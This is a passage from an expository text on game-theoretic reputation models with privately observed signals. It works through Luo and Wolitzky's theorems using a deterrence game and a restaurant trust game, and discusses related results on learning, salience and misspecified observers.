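where *U*(δ) is the rational type's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium. If *s*\* is the Stackelberg strategy, a sufficiently patient player can therefore count on almost the whole Stackelberg payoff, however small the prior probability of the commitment type.

The second condition ensures that the rational type can't produce the same record by following a different rule, and the third ensures that the other commitment types can't either. In case one with a single commitment type, all three conditions hold, so the patient player's guarantee rises from 0.1 to 0.9. It would not rise to 0.9 if opponents also considered possible a second commitment type that fights 90 percent of the time whatever the signal.

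### How observers come to expect the right rule

As in Fudenberg and Levine's proof, the rational player could copy the commitment type in every period. The remaining step is to show that opponents would then best respond to *s*\* in almost all periods that matter.

**Observers learn the marginal distribution.** Gossner's bound implies that opponents predict every public signal's probability to within η in all but a limited number of periods, no matter how patient the player is. But their forecast is an average over all the types they consider possible, so it can be accurate even when they believe in the wrong types.

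**Observers rule out the other commitment types.** Suppose opponents in the deterrence game cooperate, and there are two commitment types besides the Stackelberg type. The first fights after half of all *d*s and never after *c*, so it fights in 5 percent of periods. The second fights after every *d* and one *c* in eighteen, so it fights in 15 percent. An opponent who gives each of these two types a probability of one half expects fights in 10 percent of periods, the same as from the Stackelberg type.

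This belief can't last, because a single fight triples the odds in favour of the second type. Now suppose the opponent also considers the Stackelberg type possible. After a hundred periods with ten fights, the odds of the Stackelberg type rise about eightfold against the first type and about threefold against the second.

The general argument relies on a Bayesian observer's beliefs eventually settling down. If another commitment type kept a positive probability forever, the recurring public signals would have to stop changing that probability. That type would then have to produce the same signals as the commitment types do on average. But this average converges to the signals that *s*\* produces, by the same learning argument as before, so the other type would produce the same signals as *s*\*, which the third condition rules out. The first two assumptions on signals ensure that every public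 signal *s*\* can produce keeps occurring, as the argument requires.

The theorem also requires a limit on how long this takes. If observers learned more and more slowly as the player became more patient, the delay might never become negligible. Luo and Wolitzky prove that, with probability close to 1, the other commitment types become very unlikely by some period that depends on neither the discount factor nor the equilibrium. They argue by contradiction. Without such a period, a sequence of strategies with ever slower learning would converge to one under which observers don't learn at all, which the previous argument rules out. The proof doesn't give a formula for the period, so with several commitment types we can't tell from the theorem how patient a player has to be.

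**A rational player with the right marginal must be following nearly the right rule.** Opponents now put almost all the probability on the rational type and the type that plays *s*\*, and their overall forecast is almost correct. Any remaining error in that forecast comes almost entirely from the rational type.

Suppose the forecast is off by at most 0.1 percentage points, and opponents think the player is rational with probability one half. The rational type's frequency of fighting must then be within 0.2 percentage points of the Stackelberg player's. Since *s*\* is confound-defeating, the rational type is following either a rule close to *s*\* or one that is undetectably dominated. The second case is impossible in a Nash equilibrium, because the rational type could profit by switching to the dominating rule without being detected.

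If opponents instead think there is only a 1 percent chance that the player is rational, the rational type's frequency could be off by 10 points without making the forecast much worse. Its rule could then be very different from *s*\*. But those opponents are 99 percent sure they face the commitment type, so the rational type's behaviour hardly affects what they expect.

In both situations, opponents expect a strategy close to *s*\* and best respond to it. By continuity, a player who follows *s*\* earns at least *V*(*s*\*) in such periods, up to a small error.

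**Early losses vanish.** Let *T* be the limit on the expected number of periods in which opponents either predict badly or still suspect another commitment type. In the worst case these periods come first, and the player earns the lowest possible payoff, *u*, in each. Apart from small errors, the player's average payoff is then at least

(1 − δ^*T*) × *u* + δ^*T* × *V*(*s*\*).

Since *T* doesn't depend on δ, this approaches *V*(*s*\*) as δ approaches 1.

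### Case one in numbers

With a single commitment type, there are no others to rule out, and we can calculate an explicit guarantee for case one. Suppose opponents initially give the Stackelberg type a probability of 1 percent.

With the payoffs used here, an opponent prefers to cooperate only if the probability of a fight is at least 5/12 higher after *d* than after *c*. In case one, the rational type also follows a sorted rule after every record that can arise in equilibrium. It never fights after *c* unless it fights after every *d*. An opponent who is willing to defect must therefore expect one of two things:

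- The player never fights after *c* and fights after at most 5/12 of *d*s.
- The player fights after every *d* and after at least 7/12 of *c*s.

A defector with the first expectation predicts a fight at most 37.5 percent of the time, and one with the second predicts a fight at least 95.8 percent of the time. A Stackelberg player fights defectors 90 percent of the time, so each prediction is off by at least 5.8 percentage points. The same minimum applies to opponents who randomise between cooperating and defecting. An opponent who correctly predicted 90 percent would defect only if they believed the player fought in something like a random way, but neither the rational type nor the commitment type would do that.

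Each of these wrong predictions adds at least 0.031 to a total that Gossner's argument caps at 4.6 for a prior of 1 percent. So on average, at most 148 opponents are ever willing to defect against a player who follows the Stackelberg strategy. The player earns at least 0.1 against each of them and 0.9 against everyone else. The next table shows the resulting guarantees and those for a player whose signals are right 99 percent of the time.

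| Discount factor δ | Guarantee, *p* = 0.9 | Guarantee, *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 0.9999 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.99999 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Guarantees below the minmax payoff (0.46 in the first column and 0.41 in the second) are of no use to the player. At δ = 0.999, the player with less accurate signals has a good guarantee, but the player with more accurate signals has no useful one.

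Better signals raise the payoff that a very patient player can count on, but they also slow learning. An opponent who expects too much fighting will keep defecting until it learns that the player holds back after *c*. When opponents defect, *c* appears in 10 percent of periods if *p* = 0.9 but in only 1 percent if *p* = 0.99, so the record contains much less evidence about what the player does then. The maximum number of opponents willing to defect rises from 148 to about 1,095. If signals were never wrong, defectors would never produce a *c*, so their record would contain no evidence about the player's response to it. A player who planned to fight after *c* would then lose nothing from this mistake. The first assumption on signals rules this out.

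The guarantee does not depend on how much the player loses by following the wrong rule. If *x* + *y* were 0.999 instead of 0.7, fighting at random against defectors would lower the player's payoff by only 0.00009 per period, but the figures in the table would be the same. The theory assumes that the rational player avoids even a loss this small and that opponents rely on this. With real players, the guarantee is more convincing when the loss is large, as in case one, where random fighting lowers the payoff against defectors by more than a quarter.

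### Signals and actions with a natural order

Confound-defeating strategies are easier to recognise when signals and actions each have a natural order. Suppose that the long-run player's payoff is strictly supermodular in the signal and the action, whatever player 2 does. Luo and Wolitzky prove that the following statements about a strategy are then equivalent:

- It is confound-defeating.
- It is monotone.
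- It is cyclically monotone.

This follows from the earlier result that, with such payoffs, the sorted arrangement is the only solution to the transport problem. It is now enough to look at the strategy itself, without finding all the 0-confirmed best responses.

A monotone strategy can involve randomness, as long as every action the player might take after a higher signal is at least as high as every action the player might take after a lower one. Suppose *c* ranks above *d* and accommodating ranks above fighting. Then fighting after every *d* and after one *c* in nine is monotone. Fighting at random regardless of the signal is not, because the player sometimes fights after *c* and sometimes accommodates after *d*.

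The theorem therefore guarantees a patient player at least the commitment payoff of any monotone strategy that is not behaviourally confounded and that some commitment type in the prior plays. This guarantee can exceed the pure Stackelberg payoff. If opponents in case one also give positive probability to a type that fights after slightly more than 5/12 of *d*s and never after *c*, the guarantee rises from 0.9 to about 0.92.

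In Luo and Wolitzky's second example, adapted from work by Harry Pei, the opponent moves at the same time as the long-run player. A seafood restaurant's chef sees whether the day's catch is good or bad, each equally likely, and decides whether to cook with care. Meanwhile, a customer decides whether to trust the restaurant. A customer who trusts it gains 2 if the fish is both good and carefully cooked, and loses 1 otherwise. Later customers learn how often the chef took care, but not on which days the catch was good.

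A careless chef earns 2 if the customer comes and 0 if not. Taking care costs the chef 1 when the catch is good. When the catch is bad, it costs 1 + *w* if the customer comes and 1 + *z* if not.

| The chef takes care | Customer's average payoff from trusting | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| On good days only | 0.50 | Trust |
| On half of all days, at random | −0.25 | Stay away |
| On bad days only | −1.00 | Stay away |

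The chef's pure Stackelberg strategy is to take care only on good days, which earns an average of 1.5 when customers trust the restaurant. All three rules in the table produce the same record, so staying away is a 0-confirmed best response to the Stackelberg strategy. The old bound therefore guarantees the chef only −0.5, even though a careless chef always earns at least 0.

If the chef takes care on a bad day instead of a good one, the record stays the same, but the chef loses *w* with a customer present and *z* without one. If *w* and *z* are both positive, the payoff is strictly supermodular whatever the customer does, and a patient chef is guaranteed a payoff of 1.5.

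Both *w* and *z* matter. A chef with a good reputation has customers, but the theorem also has to rule out an equilibrium in which customers stay away. If *z* were negative, a chef with no customers would prefer to take care on bad days, so people who stayed away would be right about what the chef did without them. Luo and Wolitzky's results do not cover games in which *w* and *z* have opposite signs.

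### What opponents must know about the rational player

The theorem requires more sophisticated opponents than the classic results do. The results can be compared by how many rounds of deleting dominated strategies they need. In each round, players discard strategies that can't be best responses to anything that survived the previous rounds. Luo and Wolitzky, citing 1990s work by Joel Watson and Pierpaolo Battigalli, note that Fudenberg and Levine's results need only two rounds, rather than Nash equilibrium. Short-run players best respond to some belief about the long-run player, and the long-run player best responds to them. Customers in the product-choice game may believe anything about a rational firm, because seeing its record of hard work will eventually correct any forecast that matters.

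Luo and Wolitzky's argument needs three rounds:

1. The rational long-run player discards undetectably dominated strategies.
2. Short-run players best respond to beliefs that take this into account.
3. The long-run player best responds to them.

The additional round comes first, and it requires opponents to know something about the rational player's payoffs. In the deterrence game they must be sure that *x* + *y* is below 1, so that the player loses more by fighting after *c* than by fighting after *d*. They can't learn this from the record, since a player with the opposite preference could produce the same frequencies. They don't need to know the exact values of *x* and *y*. Luo and Wolitzky explain that the rational player's payoffs may also vary from one rational type to another, provided that every such type would choose to commit to the same strategy and that this strategy defeats its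 confounds under each type's payoffs. This extension doesn't cover an opponent who suspects the player might have the payoffs of case two.

The required belief is plausible for many states, because fighting an attacker usually limits the damage, while raiding a peaceful neighbour usually brings new losses. The belief is less plausible if outsiders suspect that the state could gain from the raid.

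Opponents must also understand how actions generate public signals. This is a strong requirement even without hidden private signals. Vong (2026) proves in *The fragility of reputation effects* that some kinds of misconception, however small, can eliminate a patient player's entire gain from reputation in the classic model.

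## What happens in equilibrium when the record is not enough

In case two of the deterrence game, the player loses less by fighting after a peaceful signal than after a sign of attack, so the Stackelberg strategy is not confound-defeating. Luo and Wolitzky's main theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the player a good payoff. That alone doesn't rule one out, but they also prove that if opponents are nearly certain that the player is rational, the player earns little more than 0.64 in every equilibrium.

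### Fighting after the wrong signal

When opponents defect, these three rules all lead to a fight in 90 percent of periods:

| Rule | Payoff, case two |
|---|---|
| Fight only after *d* (Stackelberg) | 0.100 |
| Fight 90% of the time whatever the signal | 0.127 |
| Fight after every *c* and eight *d*s in nine | 0.130 |

The ranking is the reverse of the one in case one, because *x* + *y* is now 1.3. However often a rational player wants to fight, it therefore pays to use up the *c*s first. This leaves two kinds of rule:

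- The player never fights after *d*, and fights after some share of *c*s, possibly none.
- The player fights after every *c* and after some share of *d*s.

Under both, a fight is at least as likely after *c* as after *d*, so cooperating doesn't reduce the risk of a fight. Opponents cooperate only if a fight is at least 5/12 more likely after *d* than after *c*. An opponent who is sure that the player is rational therefore gains at least 0.5 by defecting, so the player gets only the minmax payoff of 0.64.

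### How much a small doubt can help

Now suppose that opponents initially give the Stackelberg type a probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Only this type fights more after *d* than after *c*, so opponents won't cooperate unless they give it a probability of at least 5/12, or odds of 5 to 7. If the player is rational, the odds in favour of the Stackelberg type do not rise on average, so the chance that they are at least 5/7 in any given period is at most (1/99) ÷ (5/7), or about 1.4 percent.

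The player earns at most 0.96 in those periods, by accommodating a cooperative opponent after both signals, and at most 0.64 in all others. The average payoff is therefore at most

0.64 + 0.014 × 0.32 ≈ 0.645.

This calculation doesn't depend on the player's patience, so the limit is the same at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99999. Fudenberg and Levine's older upper bound for a patient player is about 0.95 here.

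The same figures limit how often a rational player fights. Each fight lowers the current payoff by at least 0.3, and the player can always earn 0.64 by never fighting. Fights can therefore make up at most about 1.5 percent of periods, weighted by discounting. The incentive to fight after the wrong signal ruins deterrence even though the rational player rarely fights.

Even if rational players rarely fight, following the Stackelberg strategy in every period can't earn more than 0.645, because a rational player could do this too. The strategy earns 0.9 against opponents who cooperate and 0.1 against those who defect, so defectors must account for almost a third of the discounted weight. If the player is very patient, most of these defectors predict the record well. They expect a fight about 90 percent of the time, but they think they are probably facing a rational player who has kept fighting,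 and such a player would fight after every *c*.

### The general upper bound

The argument extends to other games if the long-run player's payoff is cyclically separable, meaning that any set of signal-action pairs that is cyclically monotone for one response by player 2 is cyclically monotone for every response. The deterrence game satisfies this condition automatically because it has no player 2.

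Luo and Wolitzky's Lemma 5 states that in such games the rational player's strategy is cyclically monotone after every record that can arise in a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the player would have a profitable undetectable deviation.

Let *V*ᶜᵐ be the highest payoff from any cyclically monotone strategy when opponents best respond to it, with ties broken in the player's favour. Proposition 5 states that for every ε > 0 there is some κ > 0 such that, if the prior probability of the rational type is above 1 − κ, the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium is below

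*V*ᶜᵐ + ε, for every δ < 1.

The proof combines three observations. First, opponents who are almost sure that the player is rational expect play very close to the rational type's strategy. That strategy is cyclically monotone, so by continuity the player earns at most *V*ᶜᵐ + ε/2 against them. Second, when the player is rational, the probability opponents assign to this never falls on average. If it starts close enough to 1, it is very likely to be close to 1 in any later period. Third, payoffs are bounded, so the rare periods in which opponents have serious doubts add at most another ε/2.

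Unlike the strategies in the main theorem, the one behind *V*ᶜᵐ need not belong to any commitment type in the prior.

### The trust game

The seafood restaurant from the previous section shows what the upper bound can miss. These are its payoffs:

| Catch and effort | Chef, if the customer trusts | Chef, if the customer stays away | Customer, from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, careful | 1 | −1 | 2 |
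| Good, careless | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad, careful | 1 − *w* | −1 − *z* | −1 |
| Bad, careless | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A customer who stays away gets 0, and both *w* and *z* are above −1. If *w* and *z* are both positive, a patient chef can count on the Stackelberg payoff of 3/2 from taking care only on good days.

Suppose instead that both are −0.5, so care costs less when the fish is bad. If customers trust the restaurant, taking care only on bad days earns (2 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75 and leaves the same record as taking care only on good days, so a rational chef won't use the Stackelberg strategy. Luo and Wolitzky's Proposition 2 gives 0, the chef's minmax payoff, as the limit when the prior probability of the Stackelberg type shrinks to zero.

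As printed, the proposition concerns the chef's lowest equilibrium payoff, and the general upper bound does not imply that every equilibrium payoff is 0. Customers don't mind what the chef does with bad fish, so a chef who takes care every day gives them 0.5 on average, the same as the Stackelberg strategy. Constant care is cyclically monotone, because swapping identical actions changes nothing, and it earns the chef (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. Customers would even trust a chef who took care on every bad day and on two thirds of good days, which raises *V*ᶜᵐ to about 1.42.

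An equilibrium with constant care is easy to construct if customers know that the chef is rational. They trust the restaurant until they see one careless day and then stay away for good. The chef gains 1 by being careless on a good day but loses 1.25 per day from then on, so the threat works for any δ of at least 4/9.

This construction doesn't carry over directly once customers also consider the Stackelberg type possible. They would attribute a careless day to that type and keep coming, which would tempt the chef to be careless. The chef's prospects are better if customers also give some probability to a type that always takes care. Only constant care produces a record of constant care, so even Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 theorem guarantees a patient chef almost 1.25. With *w* and *z* at −0.5, the chef can't win trust by taking care on half of all days, but may still win it by taking care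 every day. In case two of the deterrence game, the long-run player has no such alternative, because no cyclically monotone strategy deters anyone.

The results leave out the case where *w* and *z* have opposite signs, in which the chef's preference depends on the customers. If they trust the restaurant with probability α, moving care from a good day to a bad one lowers the chef's payoff by α*w* + (1 − α)*z*. With *w* = 0.5 and *z* = −0.5, this is α − 0.5, so a chef whom customers usually trust saves care for good days and deserves the trust. If they usually avoid the restaurant, the chef saves care for bad days and deserves to be avoided. With the signs reversed, a chef whom customers usually trust saves care for bad days and doesn't deserve the trust. Under either pattern of signs, the set of cyclically monotone strategies depends on the customers' behaviour, so the payoff is not cyclically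 separable.

### The order of limits

The lower bound applies as the player becomes more patient with the prior held fixed, while the upper bound applies at any level of patience as the commitment types become less likely. The next table applies both bounds to the deterrence game, with the Stackelberg type as the only commitment type.

| Prior probability of the Stackelberg type | Case one: guarantee at δ = 0.999 | Case one: guarantee at δ = 0.9999 | Case two: upper limit at any δ |
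|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.690 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.645 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.640 |
| 0.000001% | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.640 |

In case one, a lower prior weakens the guarantee, but more patience restores it. Squaring the prior, for example from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, doubles the maximum number of unconvinced opponents, so the player needs to be about twice as patient. In case two, only a higher prior raises the upper limit, however patient the player is. Once the prior reaches 5/12, the limit is uninformative because opponents might cooperate from the first period.

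The two bounds sometimes give a single prediction for a patient player who is very probably rational. In case two, both bounds equal 0.64, since the player can always get the minmax payoff. In case one, they are 0.9 and about 0.92, and the gap closes if the prior also includes types that fight after slightly more than 5/12 of *d*s.

For supermodular payoffs in general, the bounds meet if

- opponents have a unique best response to every monotone strategy, and
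- the best monotone strategy belongs to a commitment type in the prior and is not behaviourally confounded.

Even then, the player must become patient faster than the prior falls. If *x* + *y* is exactly 1 in the deterrence game, ties between rules keep *V*ᶜᵐ above 0.9, while the main theorem guarantees nothing. Luo and Wolitzky list the trust game among those with a single prediction, but with *w* = *z* = −0.5 and only the Stackelberg type in the prior, their general bounds leave open every value from 0 to 1.42.

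### Whether a reputation lasts

A high average payoff doesn't require a lasting reputation, and the order of limits helps to explain why. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) points out that the patience a payoff guarantee requires depends on how likely opponents think the commitment type is. If that probability keeps falling, the required patience eventually exceeds that of any given player. At δ = 0.999, the guarantee calculated above for case one beats the minmax payoff until the probability of the Stackelberg type falls to about 2 in 100 billion.

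The simpler of the two main theorems in their paper, the working version of the 2004 article, assumes that the player can work out opponents' beliefs from the public record. It has three other main conditions for a rational player's reputation to vanish:

- Every public result is possible after any combination of actions.
- Whatever opponents do, the frequencies of public results identify the long-run player's action.
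- After some date, the player would always gain at least some fixed amount by abandoning the commitment strategy if opponents best responded to it.

Play then approaches a correlated equilibrium (one in which players may coordinate on shared or private information, here the history) of the game in which everyone knows the player is rational. Cripps and colleagues also show that the decline can be complete. Even in the product-choice game with noisy results, where a patient firm can count on a payoff of nearly 2, there are equilibria in which, with probability close to 1, a rational firm eventually always shirks and every customer buys the standard product. This matters to a regulator who cares about customers in the distant future.

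The theorem does not apply directly when signals are hidden. Applying it to the deterrence game means treating the player's whole rule as the action. There are four rules without randomness, so the second condition would require four linearly independent lists of probabilities. But the public sees only two results, A and F, so each list has two entries, and at most two such lists can be linearly independent. The first condition also fails if opponents see actions exactly, because a player who always accommodates never produces an F. If opponents instead relied on noisy news reports about fights, the first condition would hold but the second would still fail.

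Part of the proof does not need identification. If opponents never rule out either type, they must eventually expect the same frequency of public results from both, since any lasting difference would keep moving their beliefs. Cripps and colleagues then use the second condition to conclude that both types follow the same strategy. With hidden signals, equal frequencies don't imply equal strategies. In case two, a rational player could fight as often as the Stackelberg type while following a very different rule.

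In case one, the confound-defeating property might make up for what the record lacks. A rational player who fights as often as the Stackelberg type must follow nearly the same rule. Once opponents' beliefs have settled, that player would be tempted to skip an occasional fight. A similar theorem therefore seems plausible, but neither paper proves it.

Learning can also stop for good when monitoring is perfect. In the model of *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), opponents may never learn the player's type, because different types can follow the same equilibrium strategy. They can still predict the player's actions precisely, so not knowing the type doesn't hurt them. In the deterrence game, not knowing the type can hurt an opponent, because the right response may be to cooperate with one type and defect against another with the same record.

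## Observers who suspect another explanation

The guarantee for case one assumes that no other commitment type could produce the same record as the Stackelberg type. Knowing the rational player's payoffs doesn't help an opponent who suspects such a type, because a commitment type follows its rule whatever the payoffs are. How restrictive the assumption is depends on where the private signal comes from.

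### When another type can match the record

In the restaurant game, the quality of the catch is random, so a chef committed to taking care only on good days takes care on half of all days, however customers behave. A rival type produces the same record only if its rates of care on good and bad days add up to exactly 100 percent. Luo and Wolitzky consider the assumption fairly innocuous in such games, because an exact match would be a coincidence.

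A rival that behaves almost like the honest chef can still take a long time to rule out. If the rival takes care at random on 49 percent of days, it takes about 11,500 days (more than 31 years) of the honest chef's record to raise the odds against the rival tenfold on average. This delay does not affect the theorem because the player in it can be as patient as necessary.

In the deterrence game, the frequency of signal *d* depends on the opponents and can lie anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. A rival violates the assumption if it matches the Stackelberg type's record at any one of these frequencies. Suppose the rival fights after a share *f*_c of *c*s and a share *f*_d of *d*s. The two records match when the rival's extra fights after *c* exactly replace the fights it omits after *d*:

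Pr(*c*) × *f*_c = Pr(*d*) × (1 − *f*_d).

If *f*_c/(1 − *f*_d) lies between 1/9 and 9, some behaviour by opponents makes this equation true. Every type that fights at random with a fixed probability between 10 and 90 percent meets this condition. So does a type that follows the Stackelberg strategy but makes the wrong choice 1 percent of the time after *c* and 2 percent of the time after *d*.

The second kind of rival is harmless, since opponents want to cooperate with it too. Rivals that fight at random are a problem if opponents think they are likely enough.

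### Salience

Luo and Wolitzky measure this with a number they call salience. Roughly, it is high if opponents think the desired commitment type is much more likely than types that could match its record but call for a different response. Consider only the commitment types that could match the record, including the desired type itself. Let *w* be the prior weight of the desired type within this group. Let *c*₀ be the critical weight, above which opponents who face only this group best respond to the desired strategy. The salience is then

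β = max{(*w* − *c*₀)/(1 − *c*₀), 0}.

If no mixture of these types would change the opponents' response, β is 1.

Theorem 2 applies to any confound-defeating strategy *s*\* that some commitment type in the prior plays. It states that

lim inf *U*(δ) ≥ β*V*(*s*\*) + (1 − β)*V*₀(*s*\*) as δ → 1,

where *V*(*s*\*) is the commitment payoff and *V*₀(*s*\*) is Fudenberg and Levine's older bound. With β = 1, this is the main theorem again.

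The formula for β holds because Bayesian observers can't expect their beliefs to drift in a known direction, so the weight *w* must equal the average of the weights they might eventually hold. If the eventual weight exceeds *c*₀ with probability *π*, this average is at most *π* × 1 + (1 − *π*) × *c*₀, so *π* is at least β. When the player follows the desired strategy, the weight tends to rise, so the probability that it ends above *c*₀ is still at least β.

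In Luo and Wolitzky's example, the rival accommodates with probability 0.9 after either signal. If opponents give the Stackelberg type a weight of *w*, they therefore expect the probability of a fight to be *w* higher after *d* than after *c*. They cooperate if this difference is at least 5/12, so the critical weight is 0.417. Less accurate signals would raise the critical weight, to 0.83 if signals were right only 70 percent of the time.

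Suppose observers assign the Stackelberg type 80 percent of the total probability they place on commitment types. The salience is (0.8 − 0.417)/(1 − 0.417), or about 0.657, and a patient player can count on a payoff of 0.657 × 0.9 + 0.343 × 0.1, or about 0.63.

| Weight on the Stackelberg type | Salience | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 41.7% or less | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
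| 90% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

In case one the player can get 0.46 whatever opponents do, so the guarantee is useful only if the weight is above 68 percent. The guarantee doesn't depend on the total probability of commitment types, so priors of 0.8 and 0.2 percent for the two types give the same guarantee as priors of 8 and 2 percent. In the mechanic game, by contrast, the number of honest types needed per bad type grew without limit as both became rarer.

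### Two rivals with the same salience

The critical weight is also 0.417 if the rival *fights* with probability 0.9 after either signal. Theorem 2 therefore gives the same guarantee against both rivals, although they pose very different threats.

The guarantee for case one can fail because the rival type that usually fights and the Stackelberg type both fight defectors 90 percent of the time. Suppose the rival type's weight is at least 7/12, the rational player always accommodates, and opponents always defect. A single fight then shows that the player isn't rational, but it doesn't change the odds between the two commitment types. Opponents therefore keep defecting after every possible record, and the rational player earns 0.46 however patient it is.

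Even a favourable prior leaves some risk. Suppose opponents have already ruled out the rational type and give the Stackelberg type a weight of 80 percent. They cooperate at first, but if the next signal is a false alarm and the Stackelberg player fights, the odds on that type fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a weight of 31 percent. Opponents then defect from that point on and learn nothing more. The chance that bad luck eventually leads to this outcome is 1 in 9.

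The rival that usually accommodates matches the record only when opponents cooperate, which does the player no harm. If opponents defect because they suspect this rival, the Stackelberg player fights 90 percent of the time, while the rival would fight only 10 percent. Each fight multiplies the odds in favour of the Stackelberg type by nine. Opponents can't keep defecting for long without ruling out the rival, and then the argument for a single commitment type applies. So in case one, a patient player can count on a payoff of almost 0.9 against this rival, however small the Stackelberg type's prior probability. Theorem 2's lower bound of 0.63 is correct but far too low here, because salience takes into account rivals that match the record under some behaviour by opponents, even if that behaviour suits the player.

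### Observers with a wrong model

The models so far assume that opponents correctly understand how the long-run player's actions produce the record. Vong drops this assumption in a model without private signals. The long-run player's hidden action generates a noisy public signal, and each short-run player cares only about that signal and their own choice. Short-run players are unsure of the long-run player's type and of how each type's actions generate signals, and they may have ruled out the truth.

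In the product-choice game, the firm gets good results two thirds of the time after high effort and one third after low effort. Suppose customers are right about rational firms but think that a firm committed to high effort would get good results 67.7 percent of the time, perhaps because they imagine exceptional quality control. No firm can achieve this, since even constant high effort yields only 66.7 percent.

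Vong calls such an error commitment-separating, which means that, under every model customers consider, the signals they expect from the commitment type lie outside the range that any mixture of actions can really produce. Vong's first theorem is that any such error, however small, keeps a patient rational firm from earning more than it could if everyone knew it was rational. In this example the limit would be 1, compared with about 2 if customers had the right model.

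The second theorem covers errors that still allow the firm to produce the signals customers expect. Suppose the commitment type works hard 60 percent of the time, and customers overestimate its rate of good results after high effort by three percentage points. A rational firm can produce the record they expect by working hard about 65 percent of the time, and a patient firm can count on the payoff from doing so.

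Vong's proof of the first theorem has three steps. First, the rational firm's equilibrium conduct always explains the signals better than commitment does, so the probability of the commitment type falls exponentially. Second, customers therefore come close to best responding to the rational firm. Third, Vong concludes that the firm can't earn more than it would if customers knew its type.

The third step appears to be wrong, because the same reasoning would contradict the 1992 theorem. Customers in Fudenberg and Levine's setting have the right model, and they too learn to predict a rational firm's results and nearly best respond to it. The reasoning would therefore limit a patient firm to earning 1, but that firm earns about 2.

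Suppose the firm works hard in every period and the commitment type has a prior probability of 1 percent. Gossner's budget then limits customers' total prediction error to 4.6, as before, plus about 0.00023 per period because their model of the commitment type is slightly wrong. A customer buys the standard product only if their prediction error is at least 0.057, so on average at most 81 customers plus 0.4 percent of all customers buy it. A sufficiently patient firm can therefore earn about 1.99 by always working hard, so it must earn at least that much in every equilibrium. This contradicts the first theorem for small errors.

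Such a small error also does little damage. Customers who see good results two thirds of the time might think that a hard-working rational firm explains those results better than a committed one, but they then expect hard work and buy the customised product anyway.

In this example, the guarantee weakens gradually as customers' error grows. By the same calculation, a patient firm is guaranteed about 1.91 if customers expect a committed firm to get good results 70 percent of the time, and about 1.39 if they expect 75 percent. Above about 77 percent, the guarantee is less than the 1 that the firm can get by shirking. If customers expected 95 percent, a hard-working firm's record would look more like that of a lucky shirker than that of a committed firm. Customers who thought that rational firms shirk would then have no reason to change their minds, so a misconception can destroy a reputation.

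### Observers who don't know how to read the signals

Observers may also know that they don't know how to interpret what they see. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) gives the example of shoppers who see an eco-label but can't tell whether it is a strict certification or a fake. In the model, the monitoring structure, which Deb and Ishii call the state, never changes. The long-run player knows which of several possible structures is the true one. The short-run players don't, but they give the true one a positive probability.

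Their first example has two states, *b* and *g*. Customers buy only if they think it at least 2/3 likely that the state is *b* and the firm is taking the good action. The good action in state *b* produces exactly the same signals as the bad action in state *g*. Suppose the states are equally likely and that 1 percent of firms are committed to the good action, while rational firms always take the bad one. Customers then start with odds of 1 to 99 that they face a committed firm in state *b* rather than a rational firm in state *g*, and no record of signals can change these odds. Nobody ever buys, so a rational firm has no reason to behave better. It earns 0 even in state *b*, where a patient firm could count on nearly 1 if customers knew the state.

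This outcome does not require a bad commitment type. Customers suspect that they face a rational firm in the other state, and in equilibrium they correctly predict how such a firm would behave.

Deb and Ishii restore the guarantee under two assumptions about signals:

- Within each state, signals identify some action that is nearly as good for the player as the Stackelberg action.
- For any two states, the player has some action in the first whose signals no action in the second could reproduce.

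The action that reveals the state may lower the player's payoff, and it may differ from the action the player wants to be known for. The prior must therefore include commitment types that alternate between the two. If there are two states, such a type starts each round with two periods of signalling the state. It then plays the Stackelberg action for one period in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. After a hundred rounds, signalling accounts for less than 4 percent of all periods. A patient player who copies this type earns almost the Stackelberg payoff for the true state in every equilibrium, whatever other types the prior contains.

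Deb and Ishii show that signalling for a long time at the start and then stopping can fail to be enough. In their example, each period of signalling multiplies the odds in the player's favour by at most 1.5, but the prior probability of a type that signals for *t* periods can fall by a factor of four with each additional period. Ten periods of signalling then multiply the odds by at most 58, but the type that signals for that long starts out about a million times less likely than the bad type it has to overcome. A type that never stops signalling has a fixed prior probability, which the evidence eventually outweighs.

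### How much carries over to hidden signals

Vong's condition barely restricts the player in the deterrence game if opponents see actions exactly, because the player can fight as often or as rarely as they like. The positive result in Vong's second theorem doesn't apply directly either, because customers in that model need only predict the public signal, whereas a potential attacker has to know what prompts the fights.

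A mistake about the accuracy of the private signal is a closer parallel. Suppose that in case one the Stackelberg type is the only commitment type, and opponents think the player's signals are right 95 percent of the time when the true figure is 90 percent. They expect that type to fight cooperative opponents 5 percent of the time, but a player who follows the Stackelberg strategy fights them 10 percent of the time. This mistake adds at most 0.021 per period to the error budget, while every opponent who is sure to defect uses up at least 0.091. In the long run, at most about 23 percent of opponents defect, and a patient player can count on about 0.72, which is less than 0.9 but well above 0.46. The calculation still assumes that opponents know a rational player loses less by fighting after *d*.

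If opponents doubt this, they can't use the record to tell a case-one player from a case-two player, just as shoppers can't tell whether a label is genuine. This problem resembles the one that Deb and Ishii study.

Deb and Ishii's solution doesn't work here because it requires an action whose signals would be impossible in the other state, and both kinds of player can accommodate or fight at any frequency. Alternating between patterns of fighting doesn't help, because the other kind of player could produce all the same patterns. Their theorem would apply only if opponents had further public evidence that depends on the player's payoffs or private signals, and not only on whether the player fought.

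## Delegation, signalling and persuasion when past states stay hidden

Someone who takes advice has to guess what prompts a recommendation, just as a potential attacker has to guess what prompts a fight. Economic models of persuasion often avoid this problem by assuming that the adviser can commit to a rule for turning information into messages. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a good reputation can often replace that commitment, even if receivers never learn the facts they would need to check the messages.

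### The prosecutor and the judge

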